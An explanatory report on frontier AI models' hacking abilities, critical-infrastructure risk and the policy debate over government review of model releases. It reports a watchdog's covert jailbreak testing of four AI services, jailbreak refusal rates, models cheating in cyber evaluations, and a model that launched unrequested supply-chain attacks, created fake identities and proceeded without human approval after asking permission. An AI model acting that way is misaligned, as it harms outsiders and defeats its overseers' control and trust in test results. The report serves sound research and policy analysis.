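# Frontier AI and critical infrastructure: the national-security case for government scrutiny of model releases

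## What is critical infrastructure, and how could an AI model endanger it?

Critical infrastructure is the set of systems whose failure would seriously harm a country's security, economy or public health, such as power, water, hospitals and banks. Computers control nearly all of them, and the software on those computers has flaws. Frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) can now find these flaws and write code to exploit them with little human help. Some officials and researchers therefore want pre-release review, in which a government tests a model before the developer releases it more widely. The United States has had a voluntary version since June 2026, under Executive Order 14409.

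Judging the case for review takes some knowledge of how infrastructure works, how people attack it and which parts of an attack are hard.

### Which systems count, and who runs them

In 2001, shortly after the September 11 attacks, Congress defined critical infrastructure as systems and assets, physical or virtual, "so vital to the United States" that their loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy, or public health or safety. This is still the most commonly cited definition in US law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress.

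A definition based on consequences does not specify which systems to protect, so officials work from a list of 16 sectors, set out in *Critical Infrastructure Sectors* by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Five of them meet basic needs: energy, water and wastewater, food and farming, health care, and emergency services. Transportation, communications, information technology and finance keep goods, data and money moving. The heavier industries are chemicals, critical manufacturing, dams, the nuclear sector (including its waste) and the companies that supply the military. Government buildings and commercial premises make up the rest. Brown, Brown and White (2026) pointed out in *Scope Issues For Cos. To Consider Ahead Of Cyber Rules* that whether a company belongs to one of the 16 sectors will probably determine whether it falls under new federal rules on reporting cyber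 incidents.

It has been difficult to decide which assets within each sector are critical. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Department of Homeland Security's database of key assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, when it included petting zoos and water parks. Congress then ordered a stricter, classified list, which had 1,404 entries in May 2021, 88 of them in the top tier. But a short list can leave out a system that others depend on, and an attack on that system can spread to them.

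Private companies own much of this infrastructure, including more than 80 percent in energy, according to a federal estimate quoted in the National Security Archive's *Critical Infrastructure*. Local governments, however, run most water systems, many of which serve small towns and have only a handful of staff. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which coordinates protection across the sectors, works mostly through voluntary partnerships, so much depends on whether owners choose to take part, spend money and report break-ins. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security ended the arrangements under which companies and agencies had held confidential talks, and directed states to take over most of the work of managing risk.

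If a government learns from a pre-release test that a model can break into a widely used product, the government cannot repair the product in the field. It has to reach thousands of separate owners, many of whom have no security staff to act on the warning.

### Why the machinery is hard to patch

A water company's office computers, which handle email, billing and records, are information technology (IT). The computers that open valves and start pumps are operational technology (OT). NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) defines OT as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. A widely used OT device is the programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer that reads sensors, runs a stored program and sends commands to equipment. It might, for example, automatically start a pump whenever the water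 level in a tank drops. Larger installations add a supervisory layer, which gathers readings from many sites onto control-room screens and lets operators send commands back.

Early OT ran on specialised hardware, cut off from other networks. Owners have since linked it to their office networks, for remote access and business data, and have bought standard computers and operating systems for it. NIST concludes that OT is now significantly less isolated from the outside world than it once was. An attacker can therefore use a flaw in an ordinary office product as a first step towards controlling equipment such as a pump.

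A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use. An exploit is a working way to use it, usually a piece of code. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, and so has had zero days to fix. Once the maker knows, it can publish a patch, a correction to the software. The patch protects only those who install it, and attackers can study it to work out where the flaw was while others are still exposed.

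Offices can install most patches overnight, but plants often can't, because restarting a controller that runs a continuous process interrupts the process. NIST notes that owners must schedule outages days or weeks ahead, and that both the vendor and the owner need to test the change thoroughly first. Office equipment lasts three to five years, while operational technology (OT) commonly lasts 10 to 15. Some OT systems run for more than 20 years, by which time the vendor may have stopped issuing patches. Older devices may lack the memory for modern security functions, and some have no password protection. Others are in remote places, so someone has to drive out to them, and at a small utility that person may also run the plant.

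An owner can help protect an unpatched controller by putting a firewall in front of it to inspect and block suspicious traffic, or by separating its network from the office network. NIST recommends such measures for equipment that cannot be patched, but they require money and skill, and small operators are short of both. CISA's October 2026 strategy includes a plan to help operators modernise their operational technology, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues 2030 Strategy to Bolster National Cyber Defense*. That will take years because the equipment lasts so long.

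### The stages of an attack

An attack that ends in physical damage usually goes through five stages, and a language model would not help equally with all of them.

The attacker begins by choosing a target and learning from the outside which company serves which area, what equipment it has bought, and which of its machines can be reached from the internet. Most of this work is reading, which a model could do quickly, in any language, for hundreds of utilities. This would save the attacker time more than it would reduce the skill needed.

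The attacker next enters the office network, through a vulnerability or with an employee's login. Few people have been good at finding new vulnerabilities and building reliable exploits for them. If a model can do this on request, it gives that ability to attackers who could never have hired a specialist. Of all the steps in the attack, this is probably where a model most reduces the skill required, which is why vulnerabilities come up so often in the debate about frontier models and infrastructure. But an attacker with a stolen password needs no exploit, and a model can help steal the password by writing a convincing message.

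Once inside, the attacker moves from the first computer to others, collects more logins and tries to stay unnoticed. This takes many small decisions over weeks or months, which has limited how many victims one team could handle at a time. AI agents (models that run in a loop with software tools, choosing each step based on the result of the last) could take over some of this work. But if defenders are watching, an agent that works fast and carelessly gives them more to notice.

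Crossing into OT and working out what the equipment does is a different kind of problem. Two waterworks may program identical controllers quite differently, and a list of devices does not show which valve matters. NIST observes that understanding the physical effects often requires OT experts to talk to experts in the particular process. NIST was writing about defenders, but an attacker has the same difficulty and cannot ask the plant's engineers. A model can explain a manual or how water treatment works in general, but it can't supply unpublished facts about a particular plant. To get those, the attacker has to steal documents or watch the system for a while. A model could then help interpret the stolen material, which lowers this barrier somewhat, though it is hard to say by how much.

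The attacker changes something physical only after that. NIST's list of possibilities includes altered commands and alarm limits, false readings on operators' screens, and interference with safety systems. Plants have protections at this stage that don't depend on patching. Refineries, chemical works and nuclear plants typically have a safety system that brings equipment to a safe state when a reading passes a set limit. Engineers traditionally kept this system physically separate from the rest of the controls, though some newer designs connect the two. In many plants, operators can also switch to manual control. Attackers can seldom rehearse on the actual plant, which makes lasting damage much harder to cause than a stoppage.

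Many attackers would be satisfied with stopping operations. Locking the office computers may be enough to halt deliveries, and attacking simple equipment takes little engineering knowledge. Whoever overheated supermarket refrigerators across Europe in October and November 2026 did not need to understand a power grid. France blames Iran for those attacks, which Iran denies, Arab News reported. The need for plant knowledge protects best against the worst outcomes and rather poorly against moderate harm.

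### Attacks before frontier AI

States and criminals were attacking infrastructure well before frontier models could help them. On December 23, 2015, intruders cut the power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine for several hours. The fullest US government account is CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, which relies on interviews with staff because the investigators could not independently review the technical evidence. Several people operated the circuit breakers remotely, using logins that the companies believe the intruders had obtained beforehand. The attacks on the three companies came within 30 minutes of each other, and the intruders then wiped computers, apparently to slow the recovery. Reconnaissance had begun about six months before the attack, according to *NERC Report Highlights Lessons Learned from Ukraine Electric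 Utility Cyber Attack*, a summary of industry investigators' findings by the law firm Hunton.

A year later, in December 2016, a second attack used malware designed for power grids to cut Kyiv's electricity consumption by about a fifth for roughly an hour. US prosecutors later charged six current and former Russian military intelligence officers over both attacks. Announcing the allegations, John Demers, then the assistant attorney general for national security, called the attacks the first reported destructive malware attacks on the control systems of civilian infrastructure (*Remarks By Assistant Attorney General For National Security John C. Demers*). The same indictment covers NotPetya, malware aimed at Ukraine that spread around the world, disrupted health and transport companies, and cost three US-related victims alone nearly $1 billion.

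In May 2021 a criminal gang broke into the office network of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US East Coast, and demanded a ransom. There is no public evidence that the gang reached the pumps, but the company shut the pipeline down as a precaution. Within days, filling stations in the Southeast were running out of petrol.

In 2024, US agencies confirmed in CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they attribute to the Chinese state, had entered the IT networks of multiple organisations, mainly in communications, energy, transport and water. They saw signs that the group had kept its access to some of these networks for at least five years, and assessed with high confidence that it wanted to be able to reach OT and disrupt it in a crisis or a war. Some victims were small organisations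 with limited security, on which larger organisations or key locations depended.

These cases are the baseline for any claim about AI. The attacks happened without frontier models, so such models are not needed to attack infrastructure. Models could well reduce the effort an attack takes, though, so that more groups can mount attacks or one group can handle more targets. The attack in Ukraine took months of preparation and several people at keyboards. Evidence that models reduce this effort would have to show one replacing a good part of it, and the work specific to a particular plant looks hardest to replace.

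### How far a release can be undone

A model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, produced by training. Anyone who has the file and enough hardware can run the model. A government's remaining options for dealing with a dangerous model therefore depend on who has the file.

While a model is in internal use, only the developer's staff can run it, and the developer can stop running it at any time. Under gated access, the developer lets vetted outsiders use the model, or its strongest cyber functions, but keeps the model file on machines it controls. This is usually done to give defenders time with a capability before attackers get it. The review under Executive Order 14409 comes just before gated access. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the government asks for 30 days to examine a model before it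 goes to "other trusted partners" such as infrastructure companies.

A public service gives nearly everyone access to the model, and uses training, filters and monitoring to try to stop it from helping with attacks. If users find a way around these safeguards, the developer can tighten them, close accounts or switch the model off. The Congressional Research Service notes that the US government has required Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A suspension stops new use of the model but does not remove exploits that users have already saved.

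The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights and cannot recall the copies. People who download them can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, and can retrain it to remove its refusals. The largest models need expensive hardware, which slows some of these people down but would hardly slow a state. Someone who stole the weights of a model that its developer never meant to publish could do much the same. Testing must therefore happen before release if it is to keep an open-weight model away from attackers, whereas the developer of a hosted model can still switch it off if testers discover a flaw late.

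## What is the argument for government review before release?

People who want governments to test frontier models before release rarely set out their reasoning in full. Put together from their letters, essays and proposals, it runs like this:

1. Some models can carry out serious attacks for people with little hacking skill.
2. Releasing such a model spreads that ability, and sometimes nobody can take it back.
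3. Infrastructure operators repair flaws more slowly than attackers can use them.
4. The developer does not bear the cost when a utility or hospital fails, and competition rewards early release.
5. The government knows things the developer does not, such as classified intelligence about attackers and the weak points of its own systems.
6. Early access therefore lets the government test a model, warn those at risk and start repairs before attackers have the same tool.

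The first five are factual claims, and any of them could be false. The sixth is the conclusion, which doesn't quite follow from the others because it also assumes that the government would have enough time and would use it well.

### Dangerous ability, and how it spreads

The claim about ability is that the attacks are serious and that the user needs little skill. The best test would be a trial in which untrained people attacked a realistic, defended network, half of them with a model and half with only a search engine. If the people with the model did much better, that would support the claim. If the model worked only with an expert guiding it, or only on undefended networks, the claim would look weak.

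Most of the evidence so far comes from models working alone. In December 2026 Infosecurity Magazine reported that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had watched two OpenAI models break into a simulated, well-secured company network without human help. The result suggests that the user's skill matters less than it used to. But the testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the test does not show what an ordinary customer could do.

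How far a release spreads the ability depends on the kind of release. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so the premise is close to certain for those releases. For a hosted model, the premise depends on whether the safeguards hold. It would also fail if attackers already had an equally good model, since the release would then give them nothing new.

Outsiders can also gain access to a model's hacking ability before the developer releases it. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability set off much of this debate, to selected partners, but unauthorised users still got access. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, cited this case in a letter to President Trump in May and called pre-release checks "necessary but insufficient". The group wanted developers to report security incidents whether or not they had released the model involved.

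### Slow repairs

Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), now advises organisations to find and address vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", Infosecurity Magazine reported. Many waterworks could not act that quickly because they have to plan outages well ahead.

Researchers could test the premise by comparing how soon attackers used known flaws in industrial products with how long utilities took to patch them. They would also need to know how many break-ins involved an unpatched flaw. The intruders who cut the power in Ukraine in 2015 used stolen logins. If most attackers work that way, slow patching is not the main weakness, and warning operators about new flaws would prevent fewer attacks.

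Models can also speed up repairs. Mozilla used Mythos to fix 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, according to R&D World. The premise is probably weakest for software that its maker can update directly, such as Firefox, and strongest for old industrial equipment.

### Who pays when a hospital fails

A developer that releases a model a month early collects an extra month of revenue. If someone then uses the model to shut down a hospital, the hospital, its patients and its insurers bear most of the loss. Economists call such a cost to outsiders an externality.

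An example with invented numbers shows how this can distort a decision. Suppose releasing a model a month early earns the developer $50 million but adds a 1 percent chance of an attack that causes $10 billion in damage. The expected loss is $100 million, so waiting would be better overall. But if the developer would have to pay for only a tenth of the damage, its own expected loss is $10 million, and it still expects to profit by releasing early.

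The developer does not collect all the benefits of early release either, because customers also gain, including hospitals that could use the model to find flaws in their own systems. If those gains were another $60 million in this example, early release would be better overall. So the argument about costs shows that the developer's incentives differ from the public's, but not that the developer always releases too soon.

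Competition probably pushes developers to release sooner. R&D World reported that, by one tracker's count, the median gap between a leading developer's frontier releases was 49 days in the first part of 2026, down from about 170 days in 2023. A month's delay is a bigger disadvantage when rivals release that often. But the figures do not show that any company skipped a safety check. Internal records showing that a developer saw a danger and released anyway because a rival was about to release would be much stronger evidence.

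Some evidence also counts against the premise. Since April 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI have limited some of their strongest cyber models to vetted users, which presumably cost them sales. If developers keep doing this as competition increases, the case for outside control weakens.

Prior review might catch some of the cases that legal liability would miss. Liability could make developers pay for damage from attacks that use their models, but a lawsuit comes after the damage. The victim would also have to show which model the attacker used, and the developer would have to be able to afford the bill. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal legislation, opposes blanket legal protection for developers when severe harm occurs. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank that annotated the blueprint, objected that OpenAI states this as a single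 principle and leaves lawmakers to turn it into a workable standard.

### What the government knows

OpenAI argues in its blueprint that the federal government has capabilities no private company can replicate, including classified intelligence, secure computing facilities and expertise in defending against cyber attacks and weapons of mass destruction. Suppose a developer finds that its model is good at exploiting one brand of network router. The developer may consider this a moderate problem, but an intelligence agency might know that a hostile state is already trying to hack water companies that use it, which would make the problem urgent.

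The developer, however, knows the model best. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, favours regulation, but he conceded in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated economic tradeoffs. The government also has gaps in its knowledge of infrastructure, because private companies own much of it. All this supports a two-way exchange of information, which need not include a power to approve the model.

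The choice of testing agency also matters. The White House put the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign electronic intelligence, in charge of evaluating the risks. OpenAI would prefer the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian body in the Commerce Department, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). The NSA has the secret intelligence on which this premise relies, but CAISI has worked with developers for longer. Anthropic and OpenAI have given the government models to test before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank.

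The premise would gain support if officials used classified information to find a danger that the developer's own tests had missed, and lose support if government testers mostly repeated the developer's work. Outsiders can't easily find out which happens. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups complained in September that the government was keeping its review framework confidential.

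### From early access to repairs

Even if all five premises are true, early access protects nobody until someone acts on what testers learn from it. Testers have to identify which products the model can break into, since a water company can't work out what to fix from a high score on a hacking test. Officials then have to warn the makers of those products without alerting attackers. The makers have to write patches, and the owners have to install them.

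Slow repairs are a reason to give operators time before a model's release, but they also limit what operators can do with that time. Some plants could spend most of a 30-day review under Executive Order 14409 arranging a shutdown for repairs, though they could shield the equipment in the meantime. Makers of ordinary office software could make better use of the 30 days.

The NSA also has a reason to keep some flaws secret, because it can use them to spy on foreign networks. The clearest evidence for pre-release review would be a case in which officials learned of a flaw from a test and owners repaired it before the model's public release. If reviews end without any warning to operators or software makers, early access may inform the government without protecting infrastructure.

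### A test of the companies' own safeguards

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested the safeguards against misuse that developers might say make government review unnecessary. Without telling the companies, its staff tried to get attack plans from the four most used AI services: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

Each of the four services supplied usable information in less than 12 hours, according to GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026). Two helped to plan bombings meant to cause mass casualties, and two helped to plan attacks on the electrical grid. The services refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators got around these safeguards with common techniques, which GAO did not publish. GAO dated the report October 16 and released it on November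 18.

GAO's investigators assembled the plans from the models' answers, outside sources and their own experience, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. GAO accepted Anthropic's points that the tests included too few trials for statistical significance and that the results captured one point in time. According to WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, one plan had roads in the wrong places and another left out high walls that would have hidden the target.

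Anthropic raised a more serious objection, reported in FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. GAO had not measured what the same people could have found without a model, so nobody can tell how much the models added. All four companies also said their products had improved since the test. OpenAI said that three ChatGPT responses had broken its policies and that a newer model refused the same prompts.

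The test is still fairly strong evidence against relying on company safeguards alone. Investigators got past the safeguards of all four services using well-known methods, regardless of how good the resulting plans were. The test is much weaker evidence that AI makes an attack easier.

It also has only limited bearing on infrastructure. Two of the four tests concerned the grid, but one plan involved a drone and the other firearms. Nobody tried to hack a utility, so the results provide little evidence about software flaws or patching. The review under Executive Order 14409 might not have caught the problem either, because it covers models whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold set by the director of the NSA. A model could be poor at hacking and still help someone plan a shooting at a substation.

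### Danger, looking and stopping

Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the GAO report, responded that the threat was "no longer theoretical" and that Congress must pass legislation. That legislation could take many forms, and people in this debate often conflate the claims that the danger is real, that the government should review models before release, and that it should be able to stop a release.

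Someone can consistently accept that a model is dangerous and still oppose a government power to block its release, because the case for that power depends on conditions that the model's ability to hack a network doesn't establish. Blocking a release helps only if attackers can't get a similar model elsewhere. Officials have to be able to tell which releases are too dangerous, and the harm they prevent has to outweigh what defenders lose by waiting for the model. The case also depends on trusting officials not to use the power for other purposes.

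David Sacks, an investor who has advised the Trump White House on AI, sees the danger of frontier AI as a reason to oppose government control. He wrote that Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, whereas "we believe it is too powerful to centralize". Fortune (2026), which quoted the exchange, sided with Amodei and called this choice a false dichotomy. Sacks still has a point, because the more a model can do, the more harm an official who controls access to it could also do.

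Government review before release is easier to justify than a ban. The case for review depends mainly on the government having useful knowledge and being able to act on it in time. If the review is short and the release goes ahead, a mistaken review does much less harm than a mistaken ban.

But government review can become a way to block releases. The coalition that criticised the confidential framework in September saw early access as giving the government "the power to deny or restrict access" for the public. A developer that wants government contracts, or fears an investigation, may treat a request for delay as an order. The suspension the government imposed on Anthropic shows that it can stop a model even while review is voluntary. In an August letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), senators warned that users might switch to Chinese models if they came to expect sudden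 suspensions after a "black-box" process.

If the government can review a model but not block its release, the developer can ignore the findings. OpenAI's blueprint would let a developer release its model without penalty if CAISI missed its evaluation deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology concluded that such a review would bind developers only as far as CAISI's capacity allowed. With too few testers, the government might not be able to evaluate the model properly.

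### Who holds which version

The NCSC is clearest about the danger and the need for repairs. Haigh advised disconnecting systems that don't need the internet, watching for intruders, preparing to isolate damaged systems, and taking old equipment offline if nobody can patch or monitor it. He acknowledged that none of this was new. He also warned against reading AISI's results as proof that AI can reliably compromise any well-defended organisation. Britain does examine models through AISI, and the NCSC helps design the simulated networks. But Infosecurity Magazine did not report Haigh calling for a power to block releases.

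The James Madison Institute accepts early government testing but wants it to stay voluntary. Developers could share a model with CAISI a few weeks before release, which would give officials time to find threats and respond. The institute opposes coercive authority because it fears that an administration would block model releases to extract political concessions.

OpenAI's blueprint would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI had the staff and skills to do it. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block the release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), called for mandatory national regulation in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* and pointed back to this blueprint. Headlines about "mandatory"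 rules can wrongly suggest that OpenAI was asking for a government veto.

Lehane also objected to frontier safety rules becoming "open-weights policy by another name". He argued that most open models do not compete at the frontier. Even if he is right, an open-weight model that did reach the frontier would be the strongest case for testing before release.

Americans for Responsible Innovation goes further than OpenAI. In its May letter, it argued that frontier models had become too important to national security to leave to "developer discretion alone". It wanted federal agencies to buy only from developers that had completed an evaluation and received a "greenlight for release". Developers without that approval could apparently still sell to the public, so the proposal would put financial pressure on them without banning releases.

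Amodei wants the government to be able to "block or deter" a release that presents unacceptable risks. He compares frontier models to aircraft, which have to pass tests before they can fly. The power would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. He also wants protections against arbitrary decisions and political favouritism.

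Anthropic and OpenAI both stand to gain or lose from these rules. *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (The Star, 2026) reports that both were preparing to sell shares to the public, and that OpenAI's September call followed incidents in which AI models, including its own, had accessed outside systems during testing. Strict rules can protect a large company because smaller rivals find it harder to pay for compliance. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had already asked California in August to add requirements to its AI safety law, although companies are usually assumed to want fewer rules. OpenAI would also like federal law to override state laws on the same risks, which would leave it with one set of rules to follow.

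Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. Yet the government could use the power Amodei proposes against Anthropic's own models, and Lehane would exempt startups and small developers. The companies' interests are a good reason to check their claims about danger against tests run by others, though those interests don't show that the claims are false.

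Government reviewers can have conflicts of interest too. An agency might be testing a developer's main product while suing the developer or arguing with it over a contract. Americans for Responsible Innovation recommended that officials from an agency in such a dispute step aside from the review.

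## What have frontier models done in controlled hacking tests?

Much of the public evidence on whether a model can carry out a serious attack by itself comes from Britain's AISI. Its main tool is the cyber range, a simulated network that a model attacks while testers record its progress. In April 2026, the best model finished an easy range in three of ten attempts. By December, two models were finishing a much harder one every time. But none of these networks had human defenders, and only one simulated industrial equipment.

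### A 32-step attack on an office network

AISI's earlier tests were mostly short capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in one system to retrieve a hidden piece of data. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73 percent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

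Such a task tests only one skill, whereas a real attacker has to chain dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. The network is small and weakly defended, and its builders deliberately included a route through it. The model also starts with access to the network, so the test does not cover breaking in from outside.

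Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, and did so in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, so the seven failed attempts averaged about 18. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 and never finished.

In May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which finished 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to rank models with scores this close. If two models each had a 45 percent chance of finishing an attempt, their scores would differ by three or more about one time in four. The newer Mythos also completed a range that the older one had failed to complete, which is better evidence that it had improved.

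Both versions had the same name, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* concludes that a notable jump in ability does not always require a new model release. A government that tests a model before its release in April may therefore know little about the version customers use in June, unless the developer has to submit later versions for testing.

### The industrial range

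The range the older Mythos failed to complete was "Cooling Tower", which The Decoder describes as a simulation of an industrial control system. Of AISI's published range results, those from Cooling Tower are the most directly relevant to power and water.

In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete the Cooling Tower range, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the result is weak evidence of how well it can attack operational technology (OT). AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking OT. In May, the newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so.

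Models first completed the industrial range about a month after the office range. The newer Mythos finished the office range in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial range in 3 of 10, but that difference could be due to chance. These results give no strong reason to think that industrial networks are much harder for a model than office networks, at least when nobody is defending either.

No such comparison exists for well-protected networks. Zero Energy, the harder range that models solved in December, is an IT network despite its name. The evidence on industrial systems therefore consists of three successful runs by one model on a range without defenders.

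A range also has to contain whatever a model needs to finish it, including plant knowledge that a real attacker would have to steal. Cooling Tower shows that a model can complete a simulated industrial attack, which many people would not have expected a year earlier, but it probably doesn't capture how hard that knowledge is to get.

### How long a task a model can finish

Ranges are expensive to build, and AISI had only two in May, too few to show a trend. It measures the pace of progress with a larger set of short, self-contained tasks and a metric called the time horizon.

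AISI measures a task's length by the time a human expert would need for it. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then runs a model on all of them and calculates the task length at which the model would succeed 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. This means the model is 80 percent reliable on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, however long the model itself takes, provided that the tasks resemble those in AISI's set.

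AISI then fits an exponential curve to the results of the best models over time:

$$H(t) = H_0 \cdot 2^{t/T}$$

Here $H_0$ is the time horizon at the start, $t$ is the number of months since then, and $T$ is the doubling time. In November 2025 AISI estimated $T$ at 8 months. At that rate, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 2.8 in a year. In February 2026 AISI revised the estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, which would make the horizon grow by a factor of about 5.9 in a year.

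Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. At the February rate, going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes nearly five doublings, or about 23 months. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. The set has six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. (Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the strongest hacker of its day, so the comparison is rough.)

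The longest task takes 12 hours, so when a model succeeds at nearly every task, AISI can tell that its horizon is long but not how long. In May, AISI could not tell whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, and it does not explain what about them caused the jump.

The earlier trend looks fairly solid. AISI's estimate of the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months using results from METR, a non-profit that measures how models do on software tasks. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that worked with ten professional security experts, found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. But Lyptus used METR's method, so a flaw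 in it could affect both METR's and Lyptus's results.

The level of the curve is less certain than its slope. AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens (fragments of text the model reads or writes) per task, but allows up to 100 million on its ranges. The limit keeps results comparable over the years but understates what recent models can do, since they gain the most from extra tokens. Cheating could have the opposite effect. In July AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and if testers miss a case, they may credit a model with an attack it did not carry out.

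### What OpenAI means by "Critical"

OpenAI rates how dangerous its models are under its own rules, the Preparedness Framework. It rated GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading model in July 2026, "High" for hacking. In August it said it could not rule out the next level, "Critical", for the forthcoming GPT-6 Astra. In September it confirmed the "Critical" rating, the first it had given any model.

A model can reach the level OpenAI calls Critical in either of two ways. It can find zero-days of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and write working exploits for them, all without human help. Or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. A model could therefore reach Critical without anyone having tested it on a power company's equipment.

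OpenAI applies these rules to its own products, so outside tests are useful. Irregular, a company that evaluates models' hacking ability, compared Astra with Sol. Astra succeeded in all of the individual network-attack simulations, while Sol succeeded in 94 percent. In exercises on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, Astra scored 100 percent and Sol 85 percent. But on evasion, Astra scored 52 percent and Sol 51 percent.

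Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, because Astra consistently found and exploited serious flaws. The paper also found that this ability did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". That fits poorly with OpenAI's definition of Critical, since both ways of reaching that level involve hardened targets, but the two companies may define "hardened" differently. The evasion score seems more useful to infrastructure owners, because it suggests that Astra got much better at breaking in but no better at evading detection.

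Ordinary customers do not get this ability in full, because the released model has safeguards. OpenAI tested these safeguards with jailbreaks, requests written to get around a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5 percent of them, up from 59 percent for Sol.

That is a large improvement, but an attacker may need only one successful request. If every attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, eight attempts would give slightly better than even odds of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that refuses one version of a request will often refuse the next. OpenAI also monitors accounts and makes Astra refuse more requests from users the company considers risky. The 91.5 percent figure covers only the model's own refusals on tests that OpenAI chose.

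### Attacks that nobody requested

AISI has also tested whether Astra launches attacks that nobody asked for. On September 28, 2026, AISI reported that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attack activity more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack compromises a supplier's software to reach the people who use it, so one tampered component could end up in many utilities at once.

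Part of this increase could come from greater skill rather than greater recklessness. Carrying out an attack takes skill as well as a tendency to try, and Astra is much more skilled than Sol.

Other evaluators saw similar behaviour. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes independent tests, recorded in OpenAI's documentation for Astra, in which the model created fake identities. It sometimes asked for permission, then carried on without human approval. Socket sells protection against supply-chain attacks, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. OpenAI's documentation also calls Astra "better aligned" than Sol, meaning it behaves more as its developer intends. Both could be true if Astra behaves better than Sol in most situations but worse in this one.

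Pre-release testers therefore also have to check whether a model attacks outsiders while doing a legitimate task. Tests that measure only whether a model can hack, and whether its safeguards stop a malicious user, would miss this behavior. AI agents have since done comparable things on live systems.

### Zero Energy

AISI pointed out when it ran its April tests that an undefended range can't distinguish a strong model from a very strong one once both can defeat it. AISI spent five months building a harder range with help from SpecterOps, a US security company.

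Zero Energy represents the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate account systems for the office, administration and research. Much of its internal traffic is encrypted or digitally signed, administrators use a dedicated workstation, and software monitors individual machines for attacks. AISI planted no route through the network. The NCSC reviewed the design and found no complete route to the goal, according to a summary cited in Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

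A model started with a connection to the research network but no login. AISI told it to obtain the credential of the network's chief administrator account and gave it no hints.

GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 12 runs. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed and that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. This gap is far too wide to be luck, unlike the gap in scores on The Last Ones, but 12 successes do not prove perfect reliability. A model with a true success rate of 78 percent would still succeed in 12 runs in a row about one time in twenty.

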